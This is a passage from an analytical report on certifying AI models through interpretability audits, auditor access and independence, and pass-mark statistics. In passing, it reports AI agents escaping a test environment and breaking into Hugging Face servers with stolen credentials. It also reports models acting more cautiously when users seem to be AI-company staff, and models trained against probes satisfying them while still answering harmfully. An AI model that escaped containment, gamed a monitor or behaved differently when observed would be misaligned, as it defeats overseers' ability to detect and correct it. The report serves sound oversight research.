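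The practical results have also been disappointing. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they did no better than random baselines. Lan and colleagues point out that automatic labelling can produce sensible-looking features even for a network with random weights. An assessor who found a feature labelled "deception" would have to rule out that a random network could have produced one too.

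A certifier could still let assessors use autoencoders to decide where to look, but it should be reluctant to accept the presence or absence of a feature as a finding. For a property that researchers can already label, a probe takes less compute than an autoencoder and often works better.

### Assumptions that researchers leave out

Every causal finding depends on assumptions about the experiment. Activation patching, for example, assumes that inserting a new value doesn't open a route through the network that the model normally leaves unused. If it does, the model's answer changes as expected, but the assessor has found a mechanism the model wouldn't otherwise use. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions, and Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers should state them as economists do.

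Lin and Liu found that none of 10 well-known interpretability papers had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In eight of the 10, the researchers at least partly treated a good score on a measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the cause. They then extended the audit to 30 papers, using two independent coders, and again found no dedicated section.

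The larger audit is weaker evidence than it sounds. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could easily have missed a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed poorly on how much a paper disclosed, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit of 10 papers used the full texts, but it had only one coder, and Lin and Liu picked the papers themselves. Their argument doesn't depend on exact numbers, though, because an assessor can't check an unwritten assumption.

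### Testing the remedies

Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if one failed. A certifier could require all this now. Two assessors who disagreed could then compare their lists of assumptions to see where they differed. The assumptions could still be false, however, and Lin and Liu accept that the lists could turn into boilerplate.

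Agreement between independent methods, which Seth and Sankarapu's pilot requires, can also mislead. Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities passed several checks before he replaced their values. Setting them to zero had a large effect, while setting random neurons to zero had almost none. The neurons' individual effects added up neatly, and the group had a similar effect on new questions. These results were correct, but none of the checks tested whether the neurons held anything specific to the question. A standard should therefore require at least one test that would come out differently if the proposed explanation were wrong, rather than a certain number of passes.

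Assessors can also run their method on a network with random weights. If they find a convincing mechanism there, they should throw the result out. This check takes little work and would have caught the 100% scores in Sutter and colleagues' experiment, but it removes only the worst errors. When circuits were the same size, Mahale's led to conflicting statements 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random ones. His circuits therefore contained some information about the model, but two assessors would still have disagreed far too often.

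Mahale proposes measuring the disagreement and reporting it. The developer lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, runs them all, and files a claim only if a large enough share of the results support it. In his experiment the most common claim had 41.1% support, well below 80%, the loosest threshold he considered. The rule is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is right. But a developer could leave out settings that gave unfavourable results, so a standards body should write the list. The rule also measures only agreement, so an error shared by enough of the settings would still pass.

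*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a method that gives much more stable results. In 40 repeated runs on image models, the overlap between circuits stayed above 95% even for the least stable types of image. "Certified" here means that the circuit is mathematically guaranteed to survive limited changes to the data, not that the model is certified. Two laboratories using this method would probably find much the same circuit. If one used a different method, their circuits could contradict each other even if both were stable.

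A standard could go further and prescribe every setting, and assessors would then agree because they had all run the same calculation. To check whether the calculation gives the right answer, a certifier needs networks whose mechanisms are already known. Lan and colleagues recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. A certifier could require a method to recover those circuits before anyone used it on a real model, much as aviation engineers qualify a tool. Success on these networks might not carry over to large models, whose mechanisms nobody designed, but a method that failed on the known circuits would be hard to defend.

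Lan and colleagues would leave the choice of methods to the research community. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and use them to debate draft guidelines. Professional auditors could then adopt the guidelines that held up. Their paper gives example guidelines, such as repeating an analysis with several random seeds and reporting unfavourable cases, but doesn't issue a standard. They don't want anyone to rely on the guidelines until people have tested them in practice.

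Lan and colleagues argue that the field is not too young or fast-changing to standardise, because early drafts would show where researchers disagree, and broad techniques such as activation patching last longer than particular tools. That is persuasive for guidelines, which researchers can revise every month, but a certifier would need a dated edition so that developers know which rules their models must meet. Lan and colleagues also built a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against a list. In one example, it flagged that nobody had reported repeating the analysis from different starting points. The tool reads only what researchers have written, so it cannot detect a false report of a test.

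All these remedies deal mainly with honest mistakes. Even when every assessor follows the rules, a result can be misleading if the model has been optimised to pass that particular test or the developer has focused on passing it.

### What a proof could settle

Two assessors who check the same mathematical proof should agree. Proofs about software have also become much easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). One such property is that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

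Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to test explanations of the card-shuffling networks. Their reasoning was that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to guarantee its accuracy without trying every input. The method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that works exactly as described.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
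3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

For example, if the right answer scores 10 points above the next-best answer in the idealised network, and the differences between the idealised and real networks could shrink that lead by at most 4, it still leads by at least 6 in the real one. If the differences could shrink the lead by 12, the proof doesn't guarantee the right answer for that input.

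With Wu and colleagues' own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 inputs. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and the researchers then found that many of these didn't match their explanation. With the elimination explanation, the guarantee was 0% every time. A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a proof can also fail because its estimates are too cautious, so a failed proof doesn't show that the explanation is worthless.

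This is the most objective test of an explanation described so far, but it is very far from a certificate for a chatbot. These networks have a single hidden layer. Their task has an exact definition, so the program can compute the right answer to every question. Nobody has written a formal definition of honesty that covers everything a model might say. A developer could define a small part of it, such as a rule that the model's report of a test must match the log, but a proof would still have to cover every conversation that could lead to the report. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

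Proofs could help a certifier sooner with the software around the model than with the model itself. The programs that calculate a probe's score or keep the weights sealed during an assessment are ordinary software, with properties that engineers can define. Proving those properties would remove some reasons to distrust a result, but would not settle what the probe detects.

### How reliable interpretability could become

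Researchers disagree about whether these obstacles are temporary. Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the matrix explanation of the card-shuffling networks. In a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that the field is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways of checking whether very advanced systems are safe. He still thought interpretability was useful as one layer of protection among several. His team's "pragmatic" turn that December follows from a similar judgement.

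Dario Amodei, the best-known optimist, is betting on a reliable "MRI for AI" by 2035. Seth and Sankarapu take a middle position, treating problems such as scaling the methods to large models as unsolved rather than impossible.

Current evidence favours Nanda's view of what interpretability can deliver soon. Researchers who studied a one-layer network in great detail could explain only about half of its trained versions, and nobody has shown high detection rates for problems that arose naturally in a large model. The evidence is less clear about the next ten years, since AI agents have made audits much cheaper and the tools are still improving.

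A standards body could write a first edition without settling the argument. On Nanda's view, a certificate could state how often a method finds a particular kind of problem, as long as the regulator doesn't rely on it alone. If Amodei turns out to be right, a later edition could allow stronger claims. The two views would lead to different decisions if a government wanted to let an interpretability result replace other safeguards, such as monitoring a model in use. On Nanda's view that would be a mistake however good the certificate looked, and no method has yet produced results that would justify rejecting his view.

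## Access to the model and independence of the assessor

An assessor needs the developer's cooperation to run interpretability tests, because the developer controls the weights, the training data and the time of the staff who built the model. The developer has commercial reasons to share as little as possible, and it often chooses and pays the assessor. A regulator reading a certificate therefore needs to know what the assessor could see and whether it was free to report negative findings.

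### What each kind of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access and lists the tests each allows.

| Access | What the assessor can do | Tests it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
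| De facto white-box | Run any computation on the weights and activations, but not copy the weights | Probes, activation patching, stronger attacks, retraining |
| White-box | Do all this and copy the weights | The same tests, on any computer |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Searches of the training data, checks on the developer's methods |

Nearly all the interpretability methods described so far need at least de facto white-box access, but none needs a copy of the weights, so a developer can allow every test without handing over the model. Outside-the-box access is separate, because an assessor might have all the training data and still only be able to chat with the model. It can be just as valuable, since the winning teams in the first blind auditing game also had the training data.

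Access to the weights also makes ordinary attacks stronger. The assessor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, and try those first. With black-box access, the assessor has to find them by trial and error.

Casper and colleagues give an example of how access to internals could support an absence claim. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery, but an auditor with the activations could try to train a classifier on them to predict the user's politics. If no classifier could do this, the model would seem to lack the information it needed to tailor its answers. However, a capable model will usually encode what a user has just said about their politics, so the classifier would succeed without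 showing that the model used the information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it works on any kind of model, carries less risk of leaks and shows how the system would behave in practice. The last advantage now looks less certain. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The differences were small on average, but an assessor might not notice them, because newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they recognise the person, as older ones sometimes did.

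### What outside assessors get today

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. A few could test models before release, mostly by sending prompts, and white-box access was very rare.

Outside evaluators also had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. This limit would affect interpretability assessors more than most,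 because they may have to train new probes for every model.

The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for minor updates and low-risk models, and grey-box access with more information for large jumps in capability. They reserve white-box access for cases such as a step change in capability or a release that depends on the evaluation's results. A compulsory interpretability certificate would fall under white-box access, because the release would depend on the evaluation.

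Anthropic has since gone further by giving a METR team employee-like access. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that other developers also give outside evaluators access comparable to that of their own risk teams, and the right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the idea reflected a naive view of what auditors need. He said that a million documents can be as useless to auditors as none, and that they "need access to people, primarily".

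Chiodo also objected that Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, although Amodei ruled out removing a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose of the assessment. This goes too far, since a public report shouldn't explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, but somebody other than the developer should check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues describe a case in which METR read an unredacted safety document and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

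### Examining weights that stay with the developer

Developers' most serious objection to deeper access is security. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a competitor could learn from its design. To study the weights without taking them away, an assessor can work at the developer's premises, through a remote interface or in a secure enclave.

On-site work is the simplest option. The assessor uses the developer's computers under supervision, so the model's size is not an obstacle. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. However, sending people costs money, and the assessor again has to trust the developer to load the right model.

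With a remote interface, the assessor writes a test, and the developer's servers run it and return the results. In one version, the assessor first develops the test on a mock model with full access and then submits it to run on the real one. This too can work for large models, but the results can leak secrets. For example, if the interface returned an activation of 2 and the product of that activation and a weight, 0.6, the assessor could divide 0.6 by 2 and learn that the weight was 0.3. Researchers have also worked out parts of a model's architecture from the token probabilities it returned. A developer would sometimes have good reason to refuse a request, so Casper and colleagues suggest that somebody adjudicate disputes over refusals. Nobody has yet built an interface that is both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and fully secure.

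In a secure enclave, sealed hardware runs agreed code on encrypted data. The assessor can't copy the weights, and the developer can't see the assessor's tests, so it can't train the model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials used only small models that were not in production. Seth and Sankarapu put the limit for enclaves at about 70 billion weights, partly because of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights needs 810 gigabytes, while an H100 typically has 80, so the enclave would have to span at least 11 chips and protect the data moving between them.

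On-site work is therefore the most realistic option for frontier models at present. Casper and colleagues argue that contracts and penalties could make auditors about as safe as employees, and that employees may be the greater risk because rival developers try to recruit them. This is a good answer to developers who refuse all access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

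### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors could both write "we found no hidden objective" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards were poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
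|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training data and logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
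| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, all training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, beyond the absence of unknown evasion methods and flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

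The levels apply to whole companies because a correct audit of one model can still mislead. For example, an auditor may clear a company's public chatbot while the company uses a riskier model internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

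Their scheme includes comprehensive interpretability research only at AAL-3, though auditors at AAL-2 may use some internal information to look for sandbagging. An interpretability certificate wouldn't require AAL-3. The search in the specimen certificate needed white-box access to one model for 15 working days, not authority over the whole company. But the certificate also depended on the assumption that the developer hadn't trained the model against the tests, which is the kind of trust that belongs to AAL-1. A certificate should therefore state separately how much access the assessor had to the model and how much the assessor took on the developer's word.

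The top two levels are not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor has to be confident that nothing important is missing. Someone could switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting, which compares the computing power a company has with the work it reports, is a partial remedy. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and its logs account for 2.9 million. If the logs are genuine, a hidden training run that month could have used at most the remaining 100,000 chip-days, which limits the size of any secret model. However, retraining an existing model to add or conceal an objective could take far less computing power.

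Auditors would also need to monitor the company continuously, because a conclusion can become false soon after they reach it. More monitoring would expose more of the company's secrets to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining simple measures, such as rewards for whistleblowers, with techniques still in development, such as cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

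Unlike AALs, the Common Criteria levels used in security grade how closely a laboratory examined a product, and aviation levels tie the manufacturer's rigour to the severity of a failure. Brundage and colleagues don't specify which AAL a given risk requires, so a regulator would have to set that rule. Their top level also guards against deception by the company under audit, which the other two schemes mostly leave to the law.

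### Who is competent to assess

An assessor of model internals has to know how to train a probe, when a patching result misleads and how developers train models. Few company auditors know this, and most interpretability researchers have never had to defend an audit opinion. Desai argues that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Chiodo goes further and wants an audit team to have a counterpart for each role on the development team. Brundage and colleagues would let specialist firms work as subcontractors, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

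Few specialists are available to hire. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations evaluating frontier AI for safety had only a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff. Only some of these people study activations. Universities have many more researchers with the right technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students and academics to take part in audits.

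Competence is easier to test in interpretability than in many other kinds of audit. An accreditation body could give applicants a set of models, some with planted objectives and some without, and count how many they classified correctly. Testing laboratories already take similar tests, analysing samples whose contents the organisers know. The AISI auditors who classified two models out of five correctly would have failed, and quite possibly everyone else would have too. If everyone did fail, a regulator would know that the profession wasn't ready to issue certificates.

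### Payment, choice and divided loyalties

Philanthropists and AI companies now pay for most assessments. When the company under audit pays, the auditor may worry about losing the next contract if its report is unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings against auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and there are not many more than seven such developers. The firm could take on other work, or the rules could set a higher limit, though that would weaken the protection.

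Refusing payment only partly solves the problem, because the evaluator still needs access to the next model, which the developer can withhold. Desai adds that an assessor may have helped design the controls it is assessing, and that the White House accord on AI calls for outside assessment without specifying how to handle such conflicts.

A developer that can choose its assessor can look for a lenient one. Evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes don't name them, so outsiders may never learn that an assessor rejected a model. Mahale showed that in interpretability, reasonable analysts can reach conflicting conclusions about the same model because they choose different settings. A developer could therefore hire an honest assessor whose usual settings gave the best result. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms and pre-registration, in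 which the assessor publishes or files the questions, measures and pass criteria before seeing any results. A public register of every assessment that a developer commissions would also help by revealing the ones that never led to a report.

An assessor's staff can also have conflicts of interest. Many experts on frontier AI have worked for a developer, and many still own shares in one. Accountants deal with this through cooling-off periods, during which someone who leaves a company may not audit it. A long period could exclude much of the small pool of qualified people, and former employees may not be able to sell shares in a private company quickly. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company being audited, require other team members to disclose theirs, and let recent employees do narrow technical jobs.

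Evaluators who work inside a company may lose their independence even if another organisation employs them. Chiodo imagines them getting a badge and a desk, going for drinks with the staff on Fridays and finding it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Boeing's employees faced stronger pressure of this kind when they checked their own company's work for the FAA. An outside evaluation organisation could reduce the pressure by rotating its staff and having colleagues who have never worked at the company review the findings. But rotation is difficult with so few qualified people, and each newcomer would have to learn how the company works.

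### An overseer, accreditation or a clearinghouse

After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI. A government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. In interpretability, repeat audits would show how often two assessors agree. However, such an overseer acts mostly after the fact, and clients still choose and pay their auditors. Conflicts of interest have remained a problem in financial auditing since the reform.

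Accreditation works earlier, by keeping unqualified assessors out. Brundage and colleagues describe a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional endorsements in subjects such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. Their examples don't include interpretability, so a scheme for certifying model internals would need to add it. Accreditation could probably start soonest because it doesn't need a new law. But an accredited assessor can still be lenient, as the allegations about SOC 2 reports suggest.

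*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and an auditor who reported a problem would have less reason to fear losing work. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing because, in their view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The clearinghouse would itself be federal, so it might be vulnerable to political pressure for the same reason.

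An experiment outside AI suggests that assigning auditors works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors, as usual, with factories that were given auditors at random. The assigned auditors were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the limits, and their factories cut pollution. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody can yet check a finding about a model's hidden objective as easily as anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney again.

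The clearinghouse is the best of the three answers to conflicts of interest, but its fee is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out unless a law or its customers required an audit. Assigning assessors also achieves little if only two or three organisations are competent to examine a frontier model. A regulator could first use accreditation to increase the number of assessors, then start assigning them once there were enough.

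None of these bodies could make up for a badly chosen scope. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The paper also warns that a poorly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

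### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules for assessors also don't settle what a developer's own staff may tell them. The question became a public dispute on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and says he got no further details.

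Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, they also said they feared that how OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

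OpenAI calls the matter a "breach of trust". It says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what information was involved or how they mishandled it.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing confidentiality, and developers are unlikely to grant outsiders deep access if their own employees ignore the rules for sharing information. But if an employee can lose a job over a conversation with an assessor and nobody outside the company can find out why, other employees may tell assessors less, even if the dismissal was justified. An assessor looking for a hidden objective might then never hear about an odd training result that an employee had noticed.

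A certification scheme could reduce this risk by settling the rules before an assessment begins. The access agreement could list which subjects staff may discuss freely and which need approval, and name someone outside the developer's management to rule on doubtful cases within a day or two. If the developer later disciplined an employee over contact with the assessor, the scheme could require it to explain its reasons to the body that oversees assessors, in confidence if necessary.

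## Pass marks, model updates and withdrawal of a certificate

Even an assessor with full access and no conflict of interest produces only scores and error rates. To decide from these whether to allow a release, a regulator also needs to know how common the problem is, and no test of a single model can show that.

### Illustrative example: alarms about single answers

Suppose a probe catches 95% of a model's deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of its honest ones, and that 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged answers, or about 9%, are deceptive.

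Most of the alarms are false because honest answers are so much more common than deceptive ones. If 1 answer in 10 were deceptive, 91% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. An assessor can't rely on the number of alarms either, because a completely honest model would set off 1,100 if the true false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%.

### Illustrative example: a verdict on a whole model

Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective, and an audit finds 75% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of sound models. Among 2,000 models, the results would be:

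| | Audit flags the model | Audit passes the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Sound | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Total | 265 | 1,735 | 2,000 |

Of the 1,735 models that pass, 25 have a hidden objective. A pass therefore lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 1.4%. A fail raises it to 28%, so nearly three-quarters of the models that fail have no hidden objective.

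### What a regulator would have to know

Nobody knows what share of models have hidden objectives. If it were 20% instead of 5%, a model that passed would still have a 6.5% chance of having a hidden objective.

The detection rate is also uncertain. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test catches 60% of faults than if it catches 99%. It proposes using mutation testing from software engineering, where engineers insert known faults and count how many a test finds. Researchers already do this with hidden objectives in auditing games, but the results may not carry over to problems that arise naturally. At the 22% success rate that agents averaged on AuditBench's hardest models, a pass would lower the risk only from 5% to about 4.4%.

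To measure false alarms, assessors need models they know are sound. *Misalignment classifiers: Why they're hard to evaluate* explains why even labelling is difficult, because one model may fail a test by mistake while another gives the same wrong answer on purpose. Until researchers have better figures, a regulator should calculate the risk under a range of assumptions and check whether the decision changes.

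### Setting the pass mark

The right pass mark depends on R, the number of times worse it is to pass a dangerous model than to fail a sound one. If p is the chance that the model has a hidden objective, the expected loss is p × R from releasing the model and 1 − p from refusing it. Refusal has the lower expected loss when p is above 1/(1 + R).

If wrongly passing a model is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing one (R = 20), the regulator should refuse any model with a risk above 4.8%. In the example, the risk is 1.4% after a pass and 28% after a fail, so the regulator should release a model that passes the audit and refuse one that fails. If R is 100, the limit is about 1%, and even a model that passed would be too risky. If R is 2, the limit is 33%, and the regulator should release even a model that failed. This audit can change the decision only if R is between about 2.5 and 68.

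Wrongly failing a model loses its developer revenue and deprives customers of a useful product, and they might turn to a less carefully tested one. The harm from wrongly passing a model ranges from bad recipes to a catastrophe, and much of it would fall on people who never chose to use the model. A developer shouldn't set the pass mark, because it bears most of the loss from a wrongful fail and little of the harm from a wrongful pass. Assessors know their error rates, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. They could report results at several thresholds and leave the choice to the regulator. Seth and Sankarapu's pilot likewise keeps its minimum results outside the contract between developer and verifier.

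A standard can't prescribe one probe score for every setting. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect dangerous requests. At a threshold where they caught 90% of unsafe prompts in one public test set, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of toxic prompts in another. At their default threshold, they also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A pass mark should therefore specify error rates on new material that resembles the model's intended use.

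### What follows a fail

A 28% chance of a hidden objective is too high to ignore but far from proof. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in draft findings, supply missing evidence and put its objections in the final record. A second team could then repeat the audit. If the two audits' errors were independent, a second fail would raise the chance from 28% to 75%. A pass would lower it to about 10%, which is still twice the original 5%, so one later pass shouldn't cancel a fail. But two teams with the same tools would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second result would count for less.

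A regulator could delay or restrict a release based only on evidence from a model's internals, and ask for more evidence before refusing the release permanently. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade people to take strong and expensive action, though it could still help researchers and change what some staff do. That is a realistic prediction about companies, but a rule that always required evidence of bad behaviour would defeat the purpose of looking for objectives that a model conceals.

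Restricted use suits a model whose possible harm depends on its access. For example, a coding model might run without an internet connection and with a person approving every change. Refusing a certificate makes more sense if two audits agree or if nobody can enforce the restrictions. The developer may prefer to retrain the model and resubmit it, though retraining could remove either the problem or only the evidence of it.

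### Retraining until the test passes

*validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an Alignment Forum post, shows the danger with an example in which only 10% of a developer's ideas for training an aligned model work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains 100 models, each using a different idea, and discards those that fail the test, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

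Now suppose the developer trains each model to pass the same test. If a small change in the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass, every model will pass, but still only 10% will be aligned. A pass will then no longer be evidence that a model is aligned.

Starting afresh only partly solves the problem. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. The ideas may also succeed or fail together, and then trying more of them helps little. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against strictly separating training from testing, because ordinary training objectives already include many imperfect measures of alignment. It recommends using some measures in training and holding others back.

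*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this kind of training on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Models trained against a fixed probe learned to satisfy it completely but kept giving harmful answers. Harmful answers fell sharply when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. In a separate experiment, a model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

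The experiment is good evidence against banning all training on a model's internals. However, the researchers had labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to remove, which a developer looking for an unknown objective would not have. One model also answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and others often produced garbled text.

A certifier therefore needs tests that the developer hasn't trained the model on. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive "canary" data in the material to help show whether a model has learned from it.

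Repeated submission is a risk even if the developer never sees the test. Suppose an audit misses a hidden objective 25% of the time, and the developer submits five slightly different versions of the same bad model. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The certifier should record every attempt and ask what caused the earlier failure. Removing faulty training data is a much better reason to retest than an improved score. Anthropic could remove such data once it had traced Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to it.

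### When it is still the same model

A hash of the weights identifies a model exactly, but it is a poor way to decide when a certificate should end. The hash changes with any alteration to the weights, even a harmless one, and stays the same when the model is given new instructions or internet access.

Some differences hardly affect a probe's verdicts. When Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied the numerical precision of the calculations and the number of inputs processed together, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on prompts changed.

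Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, disrupts probes much more than compression, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. The AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the method, but in only 1 to 3% of cases after compression. Probes for private information degraded most, while those for requests that a model should refuse were fairly stable.

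The information was usually still in the activations but had moved. Retraining the probes on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, and a repair that used no labelled examples worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But an outdated probe keeps producing scores, so somebody has to notice the problem first. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning.

Tsatsos found much less damage. He applied probes from four base models to versions trained further by the models' own developers or by DeepSeek, and the AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, which Duan also used for the most stable probes in his study. Probes for dangerous requests may survive updates better than other probes. Neither study tested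 probes for hidden objectives.

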